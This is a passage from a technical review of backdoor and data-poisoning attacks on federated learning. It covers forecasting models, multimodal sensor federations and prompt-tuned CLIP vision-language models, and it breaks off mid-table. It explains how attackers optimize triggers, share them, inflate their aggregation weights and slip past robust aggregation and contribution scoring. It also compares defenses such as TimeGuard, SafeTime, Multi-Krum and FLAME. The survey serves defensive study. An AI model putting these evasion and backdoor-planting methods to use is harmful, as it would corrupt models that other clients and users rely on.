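Xiang and colleagues' tests of the BadTime attack give the clearest evidence of how much clean data backdoor defenses need. They measured how close each defense brought the triggered forecasts to those of a clean model. Fine-tuning on 5% of the training data removed between 18% and 52% of the backdoor, depending on the dataset. Fine-tuning on half of the training data removed 86–95%, but a customer who can retrain on that much data has little reason to outsource training. Pruning without fine-tuning never removed more than about a third, probably because BadTime's trigger resembles real data and activates the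 same neurons.

### Judging each channel separately

TimeGuard, the defense that Nguyen and colleagues propose, decides for each window and channel whether the model should learn from it. If $\ell_{t,c}$ is the forecast error for channel $c$ in the window at time $t$, the model minimizes

$$L = \frac{\sum_{t,c} m_{t,c}\,\ell_{t,c}}{\sum_{t,c} m_{t,c}}$$

where $m_{t,c}$ is 1 for trusted pairs and 0 for all others. A poisoned channel can thus drop out of a window while the clean ones stay in.

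TimeGuard admits a window to its first trusted set only if it passes two tests. One test uses a second model, trained to reconstruct the past from the future. Poisoned windows tend to be hard to reconstruct this way because the attacker designed the link from trigger to target to work in only one direction. The other test measures how closely each window resembles its nearest neighbors, because poisoned windows are unusually alike. During training, TimeGuard gradually expands the set to half of the data, favoring windows that are both distinctive and easy to forecast.

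Against the BackTime attack, this defense increased the distance from the attacker's target from 14.2 to 39.3, while clean error rose only from 17.6 to 18.0. The same method applied to whole windows reached just 14.9, which is strong evidence that the defense works because it judges channels separately. An attacker that tried to pass both tests reduced the distance to 30.6, still about twice the figure without a defense. The benefit was smaller on ETTm1, another set of electricity transformer measurements, where the distance rose from 0.81 to 1.44 and clean error increased by 14%.

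Distance from the attacker's target is an imperfect measure of a defense, since a defense can score well even when the model's forecasts are far from the truth. Obioma and colleagues' success rate avoids this problem by comparing the forecast's distance from the target with its distance from the truth.

### Searching for the repeated target

Attackers can disguise triggers in many ways, so Obioma and colleagues look instead for the target, the false values that follow a trigger. A model trained on squared error learns only the average change after a trigger, so these values must have something in common even if the attacker varies them. The more poisoned examples the attacker adds, the more evidence of the attack the data contains.

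Ordinary series also repeat themselves, as traffic does every rush hour. The defense, called SafeTime, therefore begins with movements that are unusual for their time of day. For each channel $c$, it measures how closely the values around these moments match a common shape, and subtracts the average match at the same time on other days:

$$\Gamma_c = A_c(\text{suspicious moments}) - \overline{A_c(\text{same time, other days})}$$

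SafeTime looks for shapes that recur within one channel or appear in several channels at once. It then checks whether each shape remains after the other channels are used to account for that channel's ordinary behavior. A rush-hour peak recurs, but the other channels explain it, so it cancels out, whereas a planted pattern mostly does not.

SafeTime does not delete a flagged channel. It replaces all of that channel's training targets with estimates from the channels it has not flagged:

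$$\hat{x}_{c,t} = \beta_{c,0} + \sum_{j \notin F} \beta_{c,j}\, x_{j,t}$$

Here $F$ is the set of flagged channels, and the $\beta$s are regression weights. The histories keep their triggers, but ordinary values now follow these histories, so the model learns to ignore the triggers.

Obioma and colleagues compared SafeTime with TimeGuard and several borrowed defenses on five datasets and six forecasting models. The table gives average attack success rates. The smoothing defense adds random noise to the input to blur the trigger.

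| Defense | BackTime | TDBA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 54.0% |
| Smoothing | 77.6% | 53.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 69.2% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuning with clean data | 55.2% | 48.2% |
| Fine-pruning with clean data | 35.4% | 53.4% |
| TimeGuard | 31.1% | 55.1% |
| SafeTime | 13.8% | 32.0% |
| *Model trained on clean data* | *23.0%* | *48.9%* |

Without clean data, the borrowed defenses have almost no effect. Obioma and colleagues also filtered out extreme values in each channel where they could, but this did no better. BackTime's success rate was 89.6% with the filter and 89.3% without it.

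TimeGuard's 55.1% against TDBA is not far above the 48.9% for a model that never saw poisoned data (last row), so it is less of a failure than it seems. SafeTime scores below the clean model because it also teaches the forecaster to ignore triggers that the forecaster would naturally react to.

The two studies of TimeGuard agree on traffic data but not on weather data. Nguyen and colleagues report that TimeGuard raised BackTime's distance from the target on the weather dataset from 15.9 to 66.5. Obioma and colleagues found a smaller increase, from 31.0 to 50.3, and the attack still succeeded 69% of the time. Their tests used more forecasting models, which may explain some of the difference.

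SafeTime found 2,759 of the 2,765 channels that BackTime and TDBA had poisoned, and it reduced clean error by 8.0% under BackTime and 3.9% under TDBA. However, it works only if the attacked channels are a minority and can be predicted from the others. In the weather dataset, which has only 21 channels, SafeTime flagged eight when the data was clean. Under another attack on that dataset, its false alarms tripled the clean error, from 10.1 to 30.3.

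Obioma and colleagues also let an attacker run SafeTime on its own poisoned data and revise the targets before delivering them. This barely helped an attacker that poisoned many channels. But on the electricity dataset, one of the 96 attacked channels always escaped detection by SafeTime, and when the attacker poisoned only that channel, the backdoor survived nearly intact.

### What federation would change

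Since all of these experiments used pooled data, the following is reasoning from how the attacks and defenses work.

The channels a malicious client can poison depend on how the federation divides the data. In the Milan study, each base station trained on its own traffic series. An attacker there has no other channels to spread a trigger across, so it cannot use the correlations between channels that BackTime and BadTime rely on. If every client has a full set of sensors, as the aircraft operators do, the attacker can poison all the channels in its own data, and the published attacks need little change.

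In a third arrangement, clients hold different channels of the same system. Chen and colleagues assume this for power networks, where a separate vendor manages each data stream. A vendor acting alone could not poison three channels, but in their tests poisoning one produced a cost gap of 22%, compared with 28% for three. Plain averaging does not directly suit this arrangement because the clients' models would have different inputs.

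Activating the backdoor would also be harder. Each client runs the shared model on its own measurements, so an attacker that wants to mislead another client must get the trigger into sensors it does not control. The attacker could tamper with those sensors or change what they measure, for example by holding up traffic at a junction, as Liu and colleagues suggest. A trigger that occurs naturally, such as the time of day in the household energy study, avoids this problem. That study and the engine study tested backdoors in federations, but their triggers were much simpler than the others discussed here.

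Averaging dilutes a backdoor, but how much depends on what the honest clients' data teaches the model. Suppose one of ten equal clients is malicious, and its local training always raises the triggered forecast to 20 units above normal. If the honest clients' training leaves the model's response to the trigger unchanged, the shared forecast is 2 units too high after one round:

$$s_{r+1} = 0.9\,s_r + 0.1 \times 20$$

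where $s_r$ is the shift after round $r$. After ten rounds, it is 13 units too high, and it keeps approaching 20. Now suppose the honest clients' data contains passages that resemble the trigger but continue normally, so that their training halves the shift each time. The shift then never exceeds 3.6 units. This would create a trade-off for the attacker that pooled training hides to some extent. The more a trigger looks like real data, the harder it is to detect, but the more honest clients may unlearn it.

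Real networks are more complicated than this, and the attacker can respond by scaling up its update or giving the backdoor more weight in its local training. The attacker would also miss some rounds if the server selects clients at random. The engine study is at least consistent with dilution, since one attacker's backdoor succeeded about half as often among six clients as among four.

Federation would do more harm to the new defenses. TimeGuard compares individual training windows, and SafeTime searches the whole training series for repeated targets. A server that receives only model updates can do neither. It could ask clients to scan their own data, but a malicious client can skip the scan or report a clean result, and honest clients have no poisoned data to find. Sending the series to the server would defeat the purpose of federated learning. LOGSAFE's check of forecasts on clean server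 data would miss a well-made backdoor, because that data contains no trigger and the backdoor behaves normally without one.

Scanning local data with TimeGuard or SafeTime before training would still help an honest client if an attacker has compromised its sensors or data supplier. However, SafeTime rebuilds a suspicious channel from the others, so a household with one electricity meter or a base station with one traffic series could search for repeated targets but could not reconstruct the true values.

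## Models that combine several sensors

In the forecasting studies, honest clients had different data but trained the same model. When a federation combines several sensors, the clients' models may differ too. One wristband may record only acceleration, another only rotation, and a third both. *Learning Reconfigurable Representations for Multimodal Federated Learning with Missing Data* (2025) points out that most federated methods assume all clients train on the same modalities. The standard robust aggregation rules make the same assumption. Researchers have studied missing sensors extensively, but have done very little work on poisoning in such federations. Several of the conclusions below are therefore based on how the methods work and have not been tested against an attacker.

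### What clients share

In the simplest arrangement, every client has the same full model. The benchmark *FedMultimodal* (Feng, Hebbar and colleagues, 2023) treats accelerometer and gyroscope readings as two modalities. Each modality has its own encoder, and a fusion module combines the embeddings. If a sensor's data is missing, the client fills in zeros, which the fusion module can skip. All updates have the same size, but some clients send updates for parts of the model they have no data for.

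In other designs, a client trains only the parts it can use. *Boosting Multimodal Federated Learning via Chained Modality Optimization* (2026) gives each client one encoder and one classifier for every sensor it has. *FedMFS* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2023) also uses a separate model for each sensor. The server averages the models for one sensor at a time, and the part that combines their predictions stays on the client.

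A server can also group clients with identical sensors and train each group separately. *Communication-Efficient and Robust Multi-Modal Federated Learning via Latent-Space Consensus* (Badi, Ben Issaid and Bennis, 2026) describes an earlier system, Harmony, as working this way. In the paper's own method, CoMFed, clients share no weights. They send class averages, converted into a common space so that the server can compare clients with different sensors.

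### Why ordinary rules cannot compare the updates

Krum measures the distance between two updates, and FLTrust measures the angle between them. Both require updates of equal length in which each position refers to the same parameter. If an accelerometer model has 10,000 parameters and a gyroscope model has 12,000, neither the distance nor the angle can be calculated. Equal lengths would not make the updates comparable, because the 500th number would concern acceleration in one and rotation in the other. Badi and colleagues add that averaging can fail even for networks of identical design if they start from different random parameters, as McMahan and colleagues found with digit classifiers.

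The server could write every update as one list covering all sensors, with zeros where a client has no data. Suppose two clients have only a radio sensor, two have only lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and two have both. Every honest client sends +1 for each parameter it trains. One of the clients with both sensors is malicious and sends −5 for each.

| Parameter | Updates, no attacker | Median | Updates, one attacker | Median |
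|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the radio model | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −5, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| In the fusion part | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | −5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

The zeros pull the combined update toward no change. This helps the attacker slow the radio model's training, and it stops the fusion part from training even when every client is honest. The zeros also affect plain averaging. Without an attacker, the average for the radio model is 0.67 instead of 1. *Analysis and Optimization of Wireless Multimodal Federated Learning on Modal Heterogeneity* (2025) warns that if a client sets its loss for a missing sensor to zero, its gradient is also zero, which biases the average toward zero.

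If the server leaves out the clients that lack a sensor, the median for the radio model returns to 1 despite the attacker. But only two clients train the fusion part, and the median of their updates, −5 and 1, is −2.

### How many attackers each design can tolerate

The six clients in this example match those in one of Badi and colleagues' two experiments. That experiment uses DeepSense, a set of millimeter-wave radio and lidar measurements, to classify how long an obstacle will block a signal. The other experiment uses USC-HAD, a set of motion recordings from 14 wearable devices. In it, three clients use only the accelerometer, three use only the gyroscope, and eight use both.

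A median over $n$ clients can tolerate at most $\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$ attackers, because honest clients must be in the majority. The value of $n$ depends on what the clients share.

| What the server combines | DeepSense clients | Attackers tolerated | USC-HAD clients | Attackers tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages from everyone | 6 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Models for one sensor, from everyone who has it | 4 | 1 | 11 | 5 |
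| Models from clients with both sensors | 2 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Models from clients with only one particular sensor | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

If the server trains each DeepSense group separately, a single attacker can always corrupt its group. On USC-HAD, two attackers are enough if they are in the same group of three, which has about a 7% chance of happening when they are placed at random among the 14 clients. But an attacker who adds fake devices, as in the traffic study, could report that they have only a gyroscope, and the server has no obvious way to check. Krum has stricter requirements than the median and offers no guarantee in any group of four or fewer.

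Small groups do have the advantage of containing the damage. An attacker who takes over the radio-only group on DeepSense harms one other client, whereas a corrupted class average reaches all five clients. An honest majority is necessary but not always enough, as the engine study's six-client test of the median showed. Class averages can also have fewer contributors than the table suggests. If only five of the 14 wearers ever climb stairs, the average for that activity comes from five clients and tolerates two attackers.

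### Reaching agreement on class averages

In CoMFed, client $i$ computes its mean embedding $\bar{v}_{i,m}$ for each class $m$ and multiplies it by a matrix $P_i$ that it learns during training:

$$u_{i,m} = P_i\,\bar{v}_{i,m}$$

On USC-HAD, the embedding has 128 numbers, and the matrix shortens it to a length that is the same for all clients. For each class, the server computes the geometric median of the vectors it receives, as RFA does with whole updates, and sends it back as a target. Each client then minimizes

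$$L_i = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{agree}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures errors on its own examples and $L_{\text{agree}}$ measures how far its class averages are from the targets. Badi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.4.

A malicious client can't replace anyone's model in this design, because no client loads another's weights. It can only shift the targets, and honest clients continue to learn from their own labels. The messages are also small. CoMFed reached 58% accuracy on USC-HAD after clients had sent 768 kilobytes in total, while Harmony needed 9.57 gigabytes to reach 50% and never reached 58%.

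Badi and colleagues tested CoMFed with an increasing number of Byzantine clients on USC-HAD. Accuracy stayed higher when the server used the geometric median rather than the mean. They plot this result without giving accuracy figures, and they don't describe what the Byzantine clients sent. If the clients sent random vectors, the test was easy for the geometric median, as in the LOGSAFE experiments. The comparison also leaves out robust aggregation within groups, so it doesn't show whether having more contributors makes CoMFed safer than Harmony.

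Backdoors could be a greater danger. *BAPFL* (2025) finds that ordinary backdoor attacks do poorly against federations whose clients share class averages, called prototypes. An attack designed for prototypes had success rates 35–75% higher than traditional attacks, with no loss of accuracy on the main task. The attacker sends false prototypes that lead honest clients to move their clean examples away from triggered ones. The attacker also optimizes a trigger for each target class so that triggered inputs land close to that class's shared prototype.

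The same approach might work against CoMFed, but each client has its own projection, and clients may have different sensors. A trigger in the accelerometer readings can't work on a client that has only a gyroscope. If two clients have the same sensor, it is unclear whether a trigger optimized on the attacker's encoder would also work on the other client's separately trained encoder. Badi and colleagues did not test backdoors.

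### When only one sensor's data is false

An attacker can poison the data from one sensor or from several, as *Multimodal Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2023) notes. Poisoning one may also harm the parts of the model that process the others. Suppose a model predicts $z = ax_1 + bx_2$ from two sensors, with $a = b = 0.5$. Both sensors read 2 and the correct answer is 2, so the prediction is right and training changes nothing. If an attacker raises the first reading to 6, the prediction becomes 4. One training step on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.05, gives

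$$a = 0.5 - 0.05 \times 2 \times 6 = -0.1, \qquad b = 0.5 - 0.05 \times 2 \times 2 = 0.3$$

The weight for the second sensor falls by 40%, even though its reading was correct, because both weights are updated from the same prediction error. If each sensor had its own model and loss, as in FedMFS, the false reading would affect only the first model. False labels would still harm both models, since both learn from the same labels.

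This may help explain a result in Feng and colleagues' benchmark, which covers ten datasets with pairs of modalities such as audio and video. When 30% of the labels were wrong, performance fell by more than 10% on over half of the datasets. Modalities missing at the same rate did much less damage. These errors and gaps were random, and an attacker could choose more damaging ones. Feng and colleagues left backdoor attacks for future work.

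*Detection and Mitigation Data Poisoning Attacks in Multimodal Online Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies deliberate poisoning in online federated learning, where devices train on data as it arrives because they can store little of it. A device therefore has few old readings to check a suspicious new one against. Wang and colleagues call their work the first systematic study of data poisoning in this setting. They derive a mathematical estimate of how much poisoning harms learning, and propose an algorithm to detect and mitigate it. They report that the algorithm is effective on USC-HAD and UCI-HAR, but their abstract gives no detection rates or accuracy figures. Both datasets pair an accelerometer with a gyroscope, which record the same movement on the same device. False readings may be harder to spot when the sensors measure less closely related things, such as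 sound and radar.

### Backdoors in motion data

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on backdoors in motion data. It compares ordinary federated learning with a peer-to-peer version, in which clients exchange models with their neighbors and each client aggregates models itself. One of its datasets is HAR, the smartphone recordings that Fang and colleagues also used. The attack, Neurotoxin, makes small changes to parameters that honest clients rarely alter, so that later training does not erase the backdoor. Attackers make up 15% of the clients.

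With a central server, Multi-Krum and FLAME held the attack success rate to about 16–21%, close to the 17% that even a failed attack could score with six activities. With norm clipping and some other defenses, the rate reached up to 84%. The peer-to-peer version was harder to protect. Even Multi-Krum and FLAME let some of the attack through, and three other defenses failed almost completely. Bouchiha and colleagues explain that each client sees only a few neighbors' models and compares them with its own, which may already contain the backdoor.

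These figures depend heavily on the setup. In another peer-to-peer test on HAR, the attack's success rate was 98% without a defense and 24% under FLAME, while honest clients' accuracy stayed at 96% or higher. In a test with a short attack, the trimmed mean also brought the final success rate to 20% or less. Fang and colleagues likewise found that the trimmed mean stops a scaled backdoor on the same data.

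The layout of the network also affected both the attack and the defense. Without a defense, the backdoor's peak success rate ranged from 65.3% in a network of 50 clients with ten neighbors each to 97.8% in a ring. The trimmed mean stopped the attack at once in the ring but left a final rate of 43.9% in a network with random shortcuts. The ring result is surprising because each client there has only two neighbors, one of which may be malicious. Dropping the highest and lowest of two values leaves nothing to average, so the outcome depends on how the software handles so few neighbors.

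Bouchiha and colleagues suggest that motion data is vulnerable because honest updates point in similar directions over time, which lets small malicious updates blend in. Their experiments don't isolate this cause. The experiments mostly pair each dataset with a single attack, and the model for human activity recognition, like Fang and colleagues', reads precomputed features instead of a time series. Every client also has all the features, so the results cover backdoors in motion data but not federations where some clients lack a sensor.

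### Do honest clients with missing sensors look like attackers?

In the padding example, a client with only lidar sends zeros for the radio model, so its update is farther from those of the honest majority than a careful attacker's would be. A server can avoid this by comparing only clients with the same sensors, but each comparison then includes fewer clients, so the server can tolerate fewer attackers.

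Grouping is also difficult when the available sensors change. *Multimodal Federated Learning under Dual-Axis Modality Missingness* (2026) describes health-sensing systems in which clients have different sensors and individual recordings also have gaps. A client whose gyroscope fails may send a very different update from its previous one. FLDetector, which flags clients whose updates don't match its predictions, could wrongly flag this client as an attacker. In their study of realistic attacks, Chen and colleagues argue that device variability and communication failures are part of the attack surface, not just experimental noise. Missing sensors seem a clear case, since an attacker could blame an odd update on a broken sensor.

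Accuracy is a poor guide to how much these updates differ. In *FedMobile*, Liu, Wang and Yuan (2025) removed between 20% and 90% of one modality's data. On USC-HAD, their method's accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 59.6% over that range, and a simpler method that filled the gaps with zeros did slightly better with 90% missing (57.8%) than with 20% missing (56.6%). The models apparently made little use of the removed data. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, found that activity recognition was among the tasks most affected by missing modalities. They removed each modality independently, so at a rate of 50% about a quarter of cases would have had neither sensor.

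*FedUAF* (2026) tests sentiment analysis with 80% of the modality data missing and noisy data on some clients. The server gives less weight to unreliable clients. All methods made larger errors as the share of noisy clients grew, but FedUAF's advantage increased once that share passed 40%. This suggests that a server can reduce the influence of noisy clients even when most of the modality data is missing. However, the noise was not a deliberate attack, and the error figures don't show how many honest clients lost influence because of missing data.

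None of these studies measures how often a defense rejects honest clients because they lack a sensor. Bouchiha and colleagues do show how much false alarms can harm honest clients when every client has the same features. One peer-to-peer defense, UBAR, rejected so many honest updates on HAR that the worst-off honest client's accuracy fell to 76%. A useful experiment would be to remove sensors from some clients in a federation without attackers and count the rejections in each group.

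### Can an attacker game a contribution score?

Some systems select clients or sensors by how much they contribute. A common measure is the Shapley value, a participant's average contribution across all the orders in which participants could join. Suppose a model's accuracy is 20% with no sensors, 60% with an accelerometer, 50% with a gyroscope, and 70% with both. The accelerometer adds 40 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 30 points. The gyroscope adds 30 or 10, so its value is 20.

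In FedMFS, each client ranks the models for its sensors by

$$\text{priority} = \alpha_s \times \text{Shapley value} + \alpha_c \times (1 - \text{model size})$$

with both quantities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then uploads only the models with the highest priority. This saves a lot of communication. After 50 megabytes of traffic, the best version had 97.3% accuracy on a set of kitchen activities, compared with 36–55% for methods without this selection, most of which had completed only two or three rounds.

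The server never sees this score, so a malicious client can upload whichever model it likes. If ten clients each upload one of six models, the server receives fewer than two per sensor on average, which is too few for any majority rule. The attacker can also choose a sensor that others tend to skip. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model for the pressure-sensing gloves took up 1.07 megabytes and the others at most 0.13, so clients that take size into account would rarely send it. If only the attacker uploads a glove model in a given round, the average is the attacker's model. If others upload one too, the attacker can overstate its number of examples. With two honest clients that report 100 examples each, a claim of 800 gives the attacker 80% of the weight. Plain federated averaging has the same flaw, but there the attacker's model is averaged with those from all the other clients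 in the round.

FedMobile is harder to fool because the server does the scoring on a dataset of its own. It gives client $k$ the weight

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k A_k \Delta L_k}{\sum_j n_j A_j \Delta L_j}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of examples, $A_k$ is the accuracy of the client's model, and $\Delta L_k$ is how much that model reduces the loss compared with the current shared model. A client that sends random numbers should score badly. A client with a well-made backdoor should score well, because its model is accurate on the server's clean data. The attacker could even raise its weight by training more carefully than the honest clients do.

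The formula also fails if the server applies it to harmful updates. Suppose three clients have equal amounts of data. Two honest models each have an accuracy of 0.6 and reduce the loss by 1, and a malicious model has an accuracy of 0.1 and increases the loss by 20. The products of accuracy and loss reduction are 0.6, 0.6 and −2, which sum to −0.8. Dividing by this sum gives each honest client a weight of −0.75 and the attacker a weight of 2.5, so the server would reverse the honest updates and amplify the malicious one. Liu, Wang and Yuan say that their method eliminates clients that do not improve the model, and it has to do so before the weighting to prevent this.

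Attacks on contribution scores do exist in general federated learning. In *ACE* (2024), malicious clients craft their updates to maximize the total contribution that the server measures:

$$\max \sum_{i} E(\hat{g}_i)$$

Here $E$ is the server's scoring method and $\hat{g}_i$ is the update that malicious client $i$ sends. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) cites further work in which attackers manipulated the scores by poisoning data. A higher score may bring the attacker a larger reward, and in a system like FedMobile it would also bring more influence over the model. An attacker could then earn a high score in early rounds and use the influence later, but FedMobile would limit this tactic because it recalculates its weights in every round. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Liu, Wang and Yuan report an experiment in which a client tries to manipulate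 sensor selection or its own weight.

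## Backdoors in shared prompts for vision-language models

When clients have different sensors, the server may be able to combine little of their models. In contrast, clients that adapt a vision-language model by prompt learning all share the same small component, a few vectors that take the place of words in a caption. The rest of the model stays frozen, so a malicious client cannot change its weights. Three teams have still planted backdoors through shared prompts. But their attackers also optimize the trigger, and a good enough trigger might fool the frozen model without any poisoning.

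### How CLIP classifies an image

All three teams attacked CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), an OpenAI model with two encoders. One turns an image into an embedding, and the other turns text into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained the encoders on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet to make the embeddings of matching images and captions similar and those of mismatched ones dissimilar. To classify a photo, a user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". CLIP then picks the class whose caption embedding is most similar to the photo's embedding.

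Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *BadCLIP*, give the probability of class $i$ for an image $x$ as

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(f(x),\, g(V, c_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\text{sim}(f(x),\, g(V, c_j))/\tau\big)}$$

Here $f$ is the image encoder, $g$ is the text encoder, $V$ stands for the context words ("a photo of a"), and $c_i$ is the name of class $i$. The function sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probabilities.

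Suppose the temperature is 0.01, and a photo of a cat has a similarity of 0.28 with the cat caption and 0.25 with the dog caption. Dividing by the temperature gives 28 and 25, so the odds are $e^3$, or about 20 to 1, and "cat" gets a probability of 95%. If a trigger changes the similarities to 0.26 and 0.29, the odds reverse and the probability of "cat" falls to 5%. Because the temperature is low, an attacker needs to shift the similarities only slightly.

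### What a shared prompt can and cannot do

In prompt learning, the context $V$ is a set of trainable vectors instead of ordinary words. A common choice is four vectors of 512 numbers each, or 2,048 parameters in total, while CLIP itself has well over a hundred million. Clients train and share only these vectors, while the class names and both encoders stay fixed.

The prompt changes only the captions' embeddings, and it changes them in the same way for every image, with or without a trigger. The trigger therefore has to move the image's embedding by itself. At most, a poisoned prompt can place the target caption's embedding near those of triggered images while keeping clean images closest to their own captions.

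BadCLIP, by Bai and colleagues, avoided this limit in a centralized setting, where the attacker is a company that trains prompts and supplies them to customers. The attack uses a small network to produce a different prompt for each image, so a trigger in the image also changes the captions. On average over 11 datasets, it succeeded on 99.5% of images from classes it had trained on and 99.0% of images from new classes. With a fixed prompt, the rates were 95.3% and 2.2%, so the backdoor was strong on the attacker's training classes but rarely worked on new ones.

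### Two attacks on federated prompts

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *BadPromptFL*, trained the malicious clients' prompts to minimize

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda L_{\text{backdoor}}, \qquad L_{\text{backdoor}} = -\,\text{sim}\big(f(x+\delta),\, g(V, c_{\text{target}})\big)$$

The first term keeps the prompt accurate on ordinary images. The second pulls images with the trigger $\delta$ toward the caption of the target class, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attackers train the prompt and the trigger in turn, holding the other fixed. They send the server only their prompts, but they also exchange triggers privately and average them, so they all use the same one.

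Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025), in *SABRE-FL*, adapted BadCLIP to federated learning. Their malicious clients add a trigger to some of their images, relabel those images as the target class, and train on the mixture. They optimize the trigger so that

$$\text{sim}\big(f(x+\delta),\, g(V, c_{\text{target}})\big) > \text{sim}\big(f(x+\delta),\, g(V, c_{\text{true}})\big)$$

In this attack, each malicious client has its own trigger. In both attacks, the trigger is barely visible noise over the whole image.

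The table compares attack success rates, in percent, under plain averaging on four datasets that both papers use. All figures are for the ViT-B/16 encoder design. "Separate classes" means each client holds images of different classes.

| Dataset | BadPromptFL, evenly spread data | BadPromptFL, separate classes | Khan and colleagues' attack | Clean accuracy under Khan and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
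| Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog) | 63.3 | 68.2 | 16.3 | 94.2 |
| Flowers (102 species) | 83.5 | 95.5 | 41.7 | 77.9 |
| DTD (47 textures) | 67.4 | 71.5 | 34.8 | 65.6 |
| Aircraft (100 variants) | 85.5 | 95.1 | 93.9 | 32.8 |

BadPromptFL succeeded more than 80% of the time in 25 of 32 tests, which covered eight datasets, two encoders and two ways of dividing the data. Its lowest success rate was 31.9%, on Pets with the ResNet-50 encoder. Khan and colleagues' attack succeeded 20.6% of the time on Food101, an image dataset covering 101 dishes.

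Both attacks left clean accuracy almost unchanged. With evenly spread data, BadPromptFL lowered it by at most 1.6 percentage points. The drop with separate classes is less certain. Zhang and colleagues write that accuracy on Flowers fell from 64.5% to 61.1%, but their table lists those figures for DTD and shows the attacked prompt reaching 91.8% on Flowers. The table also gives 64.53% as the accuracy without an attack for both datasets and, with ViT-B/16, lists the same accuracy for the trained Flowers and Pets prompts as for the untrained ones. Some of the attack-free figures are therefore probably misplaced.

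### Why the success rates differ

The two papers differ in almost every setting, and Zhang and colleagues do not state the share of malicious clients behind their main results. In a separate test with 10–40% malicious clients, BadPromptFL's success rate mostly approached 100% once the share passed 20%. Khan and colleagues used 25% malicious clients and needed 50% or more to exceed an 80% success rate on most datasets. The share of malicious clients is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between the papers' results.

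Noise strength explains only part of the difference in success rates between the two attacks. BadPromptFL can change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 255, and Khan and colleagues' attack by up to 4, apparently on the same scale. When Khan and colleagues doubled their limit, their success rate rose from 34.8% to 51.4% on DTD and from 20.6% to 33.5% on Food101. It stayed about the same on Aircraft and fell to 6.0% on Pets, where BadPromptFL reached 63–68% with noise of the same strength.

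Khan and colleagues' attack also succeeded more often with longer trigger training. Going from one training pass to five raised its success rate from 3.0% to 22.6% on Food101 and from 61.7% to 87.6% on Aircraft. BadPromptFL keeps adjusting its trigger over 100 rounds, although its success rate was already high after 10 to 20.

The shared trigger may matter most. If four attackers all train on the same trigger, their prompts reinforce one another when averaged, as extra attackers did in Lian and colleagues' image tests. With separate triggers, only one of the averaged prompts has learned the trigger in a given image. Neither prompt paper compares shared and separate triggers, so this explanation is untested.

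The success of both attacks varies by dataset. The success rate is lowest on Pets in all four sets of BadPromptFL tests and in Khan and colleagues' main results, and it is high on Aircraft in both papers. CLIP distinguishes breeds of cats and dogs well but often confuses aircraft variants. When several captions are almost equally similar to an image, a small change in similarity can put the target caption ahead. In Khan and colleagues' results, success is lowest where clean accuracy is highest, but on Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, BadPromptFL succeeded 92% of the time with a clean accuracy of about 95%.

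Khan and colleagues' attack success rates also vary widely between experiments. On Caltech101, their attack succeeded 58.2% of the time in one test without a defense, but 22–33% of the time in tests that varied how unevenly the classes were spread. On Food101, the rate went from 36.0% to 14.7%, 36.1%, 71.6% and 56.7% as the classes became more unevenly spread. Because there is no steady trend, a difference of ten or twenty percentage points between two settings may be due to chance.

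### Attacks borrowed from image classifiers

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowFPT*, tested whether older backdoor attacks work on shared prompts. They divided each dataset among 20 clients with five classes each and made one client malicious. In their own attack, ShadowFPT, the attacker optimizes a trigger before federated training begins. The trigger is a square patch covering about 2% of the image. The attacker optimizes it so that the frozen encoder places patched images near the caption of the target class and so that the encoder's intermediate outputs match those for real images of that class. During training, the attacker keeps adapting the patch to the current shared prompt and trains its own prompt on clean and patched images.

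The table gives attack success rates, in percent, under plain averaging. UCF101 contains images of human actions. The ShadowFPT figures are for a version that prepares the patch on public ImageNet images.

| Attack | Trigger | Caltech101 | Flowers | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed pattern | 2.1 | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| Neurotoxin | Fixed pattern, hidden in rarely changed parameters | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
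| Blended | Faint overlay | 24.5 | 27.9 | 52.4 |
| A3FL | Optimized during training | 64.6 | 97.9 | 49.9 |
| ShadowFPT | Optimized before and during training | 92.4 | 100 | 100 |

Neurotoxin, which succeeded up to 98% of the time on motion data, almost completely fails against shared prompts. This may be because a prompt has so few parameters that honest clients update nearly all of them. Attackers also made up only 5% of the clients in this test, compared with 15% in the motion-data test. A3FL does much better because it fits the trigger to the shared model. An attacker who can change only a prompt apparently has to focus mostly on the trigger.

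The figures for the older attacks contain some errors. Bad-PFL, an attack designed for personalized models, has the same success rates on Caltech101 for text prompts as for visual prompts (learned vectors added to the image encoder's input) under all nine aggregation rules. The accuracies are also identical under eight of the nine. Two separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce so many identical results.

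### Standard defenses on prompts

Robust aggregation can treat a prompt like any other client update because all clients' prompts have the same length. How well it works depends on the attack. The table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, both in percent, for BadPromptFL with the ResNet-50 encoder and separate classes. EuroSAT is a set of satellite images. Added noise is the technique behind differential privacy, and the multi-metric defense flags updates with an unusual magnitude or direction.

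| Defense | Caltech101 | Flowers | EuroSAT | UCF101 | DTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Untrained prompt, no attack* | *86.0 / –* | *66.0 / –* | *37.5 / –* | *61.4 / –* | *40.4 / –* |
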